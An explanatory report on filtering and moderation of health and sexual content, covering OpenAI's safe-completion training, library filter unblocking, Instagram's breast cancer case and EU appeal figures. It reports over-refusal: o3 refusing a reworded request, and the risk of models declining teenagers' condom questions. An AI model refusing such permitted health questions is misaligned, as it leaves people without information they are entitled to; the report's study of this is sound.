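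An age limit would be a poor compromise for the condom leaflet if the clinic wrote it partly for teenagers. The table gives an age check on exempt material a penalty of 2, but if half of the intended readers are under the age limit, the true penalty might be nearly as high as for a wrong block. A warning label would let teenagers read the leaflet, but would do little to keep younger children away from erotica.

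### Safe completion in chatbots

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe completions.

OpenAI had trained its earlier models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse, so small changes in wording affected the response too much. When a user asked the o3 model for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, it gave full calculations. It refused when the request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although either version could come from a fireworks professional or a bomb-maker.

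Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of trying to infer the user's purpose. It has two stages. In the first, a model reads OpenAI's written policy for the type of request and writes an example reply. The reply can answer in full, give general guidance without the risky detail, or decline with a reason and suggest alternatives. A second model removes the unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains the chatbot on the remaining replies and the reasoning behind them. The policy is left out of the training prompts so the chatbot learns to apply it from memory.

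In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces replies and receives a reward for each one:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here *s* is a safety score and *h* a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1. A reply with a serious violation gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A reply with a minor violation loses only part of the reward. A reply can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

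Suppose somebody asks a question that would be risky to answer in full. With invented scores, a full answer might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A flat refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance that suggests where to get expert help might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, by far the highest of the three.

A full answer about how to use a condom is safe for almost anyone who asks, so it should earn the highest reward. But if the policy behind the safety score treated explicit anatomical words as a violation, training would teach the chatbot to give vague advice about condoms. The developer therefore still needs a well-written health exception.

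Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. For each of 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people rated the replies without knowing which model had written them.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models: replies rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched models: reply rated more helpful | 30% | 53% |
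| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: replies rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: reply rated more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures exclude ties. The matched models are better evidence, because GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in many ways besides the new training. The matched models' results suggest that this training made replies considerably more helpful and no less safe.

The unsafe replies were also less harmful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, an automated grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But in the matched comparison, the new training slightly increased the share of unsafe replies to malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe.

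A larger automated test with about 9,000 prompts included erotic content, but none of the results are specific to sexual health questions. *Health-ORSC-Bench* reports high refusal and safe-completion rates for GPT-5, but these rates also don't show how often a person with a harmless health question gets a full answer.

A more recent method, *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps a model's refusals but steers their wording toward explanations and constructive alternatives. This could help users when the model is right to refuse, but refusing a teenager's question about condoms with a polite explanation would still be over-refusal.

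### Switching off the filter on request

A person can also apply a purpose exception after a filter has blocked something. The Children's Internet Protection Act lets school and library staff disable the filter "for bona fide research or other lawful purposes". Since reading almost any legal material is a lawful purpose, the librarian doesn't have to assess the page or the reader's motives.

The Act ties its conditions to two funding programmes. A memo by the lawyer Theresa Chmara, included with ACLU of Washington's *A FAQ on Library Filtering Policies in Washington State* (2012), quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that one programme lets staff disable the filter for adults and minors, and the other only for adults. Whether a seventeen-year-old can use an unfiltered computer may therefore depend on which funding the library takes. Staff can still unblock a particular site for a reader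 of any age if the filter blocked it by mistake.

In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the law, partly because unblocking seemed easy. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a library user "need only ask a librarian to unblock" a site. The government's lawyer had told the Court that users wouldn't have to explain why. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that there was "little to this case" if librarians unblocked material for adults without significant delay. He added that an adult whose access was substantially burdened could bring a separate challenge. According to the Washington State Library, the Federal Communications Commission requires libraries to have a procedure for unblocking the filter when an adult asks.

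Some libraries made it hard for adults to have filters turned off. Anten, in *Please Disable the Entire Filter*, describes a policy in Phoenix, Arizona, that barred librarians from removing filters even when an adult asked. The ACLU of Rhode Island found that the organisation that ran a state-wide library filter blocked more than the law required and did not arrange for adults to have it turned off.

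The North Central Regional Library District in Washington State unblocked individual pages but wouldn't disable the whole filter. According to Seattle Weekly, it judged the merits of each adult's request. This meant judging people's purposes, which the law had allowed librarians to avoid. The plaintiffs included a student researching tobacco use for an assignment and a photographer looking for information on art galleries and health. In 2012, after more than five years of litigation, a federal judge upheld the policy, partly because most branches were small and only one had a partition around the children's area.

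The ACLU of Washington warned other libraries not to copy the policy or make people wait 72 hours for access to a site. That wait could make the exception useless to someone with an assignment due the next day or an urgent question about contraception.

Readers also have to know what they are missing and be willing to ask for it. The Camdenton school district in Missouri was sued over a filter that blocked sites supporting LGBTQ+ people. The district let students request unblocking anonymously, but the judge found that the process still stigmatised them and was ineffective if they didn't know what the filter had blocked. The district agreed to stop blocking the sites and pay $125,000 in legal fees.

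The American Library Association's *Internet Filtering* says that unblocking often doesn't happen because some staff are unwilling to do it, some don't control the filter, and others aren't sure what the law protects. The association had sued to overturn the law and gives no figure for how often requests fail.

More recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Accessing LGBTQ+ Content in One US State*, Oltmann tested filters in nearly 30 library systems in a state in the conservative South and found that LGBTQ+ content was overwhelmingly accessible. Adults have less need to request unblocking if the filter blocks little lawful material. The result may not extend to explicit health advice, which is more likely to resemble the material the filters are meant to block.

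### The breast cancer post on Instagram

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted an image on Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. The image contained eight photographs of symptoms with short descriptions, and five of the photographs showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post, even though Facebook's rules, which also applied to Instagram, allowed uncovered nipples for breast cancer awareness.

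The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* reports that the automated systems failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image and showed its purpose. The systems relied on the pictures instead.

The user appealed, but the Board couldn't establish that a person had ever looked at the post. Facebook restored it in December, after the Board took the case, and then argued that there was nothing left to decide. It also argued that the Board should consider only the outcome, not whether a machine or a person had made the decision. The Board disagreed on both points. Pink October was over by the time the post returned, so restoring it couldn't undo all the harm.

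The Board recommended that Facebook tell users when it has removed their content automatically and let them appeal to a person. It also recommended that Facebook continuously audit a statistically representative sample of automated removals, and publish how many removals it makes under each rule and what share it reverses after human review.

Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025) reports that Instagram began using improved methods to detect text about breast cancer in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, these methods contributed to Instagram sending human reviewers 2,500 more posts that it would previously have removed. The system uses the exception to choose a milder action than removal, and a person makes the final decision. The figure counts posts sent for review and doesn't show how many the reviewers allowed.

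Similar errors still occur on social media. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) mentions a post about self-examination for cancer that a platform wrongly removed under its nudity rules.

Later Oversight Board cases have also dealt with people trying to raise awareness. In 2026 the Board considered two videos of sexual harassment on public transport, posted to condemn it. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta should widen its exceptions and give reviewers clearer guidance on such content. In a case tied to an awareness week, the Board told Meta to prepare for surges in activity, when it could wrongly remove public-interest posts. A platform might do this by testing its classifier on health posts and adding reviewers before a campaign such as Pink October.

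### Language models as reviewers

Meta's move from human to AI review could mean that a model reviews appeals instead of a person. A second model can correct the first if it receives more context or is more accurate. But if both models see the same text and have similar training, they will probably make many of the same mistakes.

When Meta announced its plans in March 2026, the Board's four co-chairs said in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) that the newer models might reduce wrongful removals and explain decisions better. But they also warned that such models still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, called for regular audits of actual performance, and asked Meta to publish its test results.

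The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes an inquiry the Board opened on 1 October. The Board asked for evidence on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, which cases people should review, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the models. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans to write guidance for the whole industry.

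CyberWell, a group that works against online antisemitism, warns in its submission, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), that jokes and disclaimers can make hateful posts look harmless. The Board therefore can't look only at wrongful removals. An audit of removed posts alone would miss any hateful post that a model had allowed because of a false claim to be educational.

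### What appeal figures measure

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions, first with the platform and then with an independent body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally.

Reversal rates vary greatly between platforms. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. The rate was 46.2% for TikTok and 9.6% for YouTube. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, receive weaker complaints or review them less generously, but the rates alone can't show which.

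The way a platform counts appeals also affects its approval rate. Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that Tumblr, the company's blogging platform, approved 43% of its EU appeals in the first half of 2025, rejected 39% and classed 19% as duplicates. Without the duplicates, the approval rate is 52%.

Independent bodies find fault more often. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52% of the removals for which it could examine the content. These are some of its results by type of rule:

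| Rule behind the removal | Reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 229 | 111 (48%) |
| Restricted goods and services | 100 | 65 (65%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 18 | 10 (56%) |

Meta's rules on restricted goods cover drugs, so this category may include health information that a system misclassified as an offer to sell medicine. The table doesn't show how many of the overturned removals involved a purpose exception.

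In Maynard's tally, 85.5% of 7,770 independent decisions went against the platforms, a much higher figure. Missing evidence may explain much of the difference. When a platform doesn't send the disputed content, Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default, and it did so in 72% of its decisions. Platforms lost 88% of its cases counting those defaults, but 59% of the cases it actually reviewed, which included complaints about content that platforms had left up.

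These percentages cover only decisions that somebody challenged, so they don't measure the error rate of moderation as a whole. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 health posts, users appeal 100 of the removals, and the platform decides every appeal correctly, restoring 50 posts. The reversal rate is 50%, but the share of wrongful removals could be from 5%, if all 900 unappealed posts broke the rules, to 95%, if none did.

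Some users may have good reasons not to appeal. Appeals Centre Europe's independent reviews took 65 days on average, too long for a post about a month-long campaign. Platforms can also suspend users who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints, and Maynard counts about 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube in six months. Most may have been justified, but a small charity might hesitate to challenge every removal. The random audit that the Oversight Board recommended in the breast cancer case would include posts by people who never appealed.
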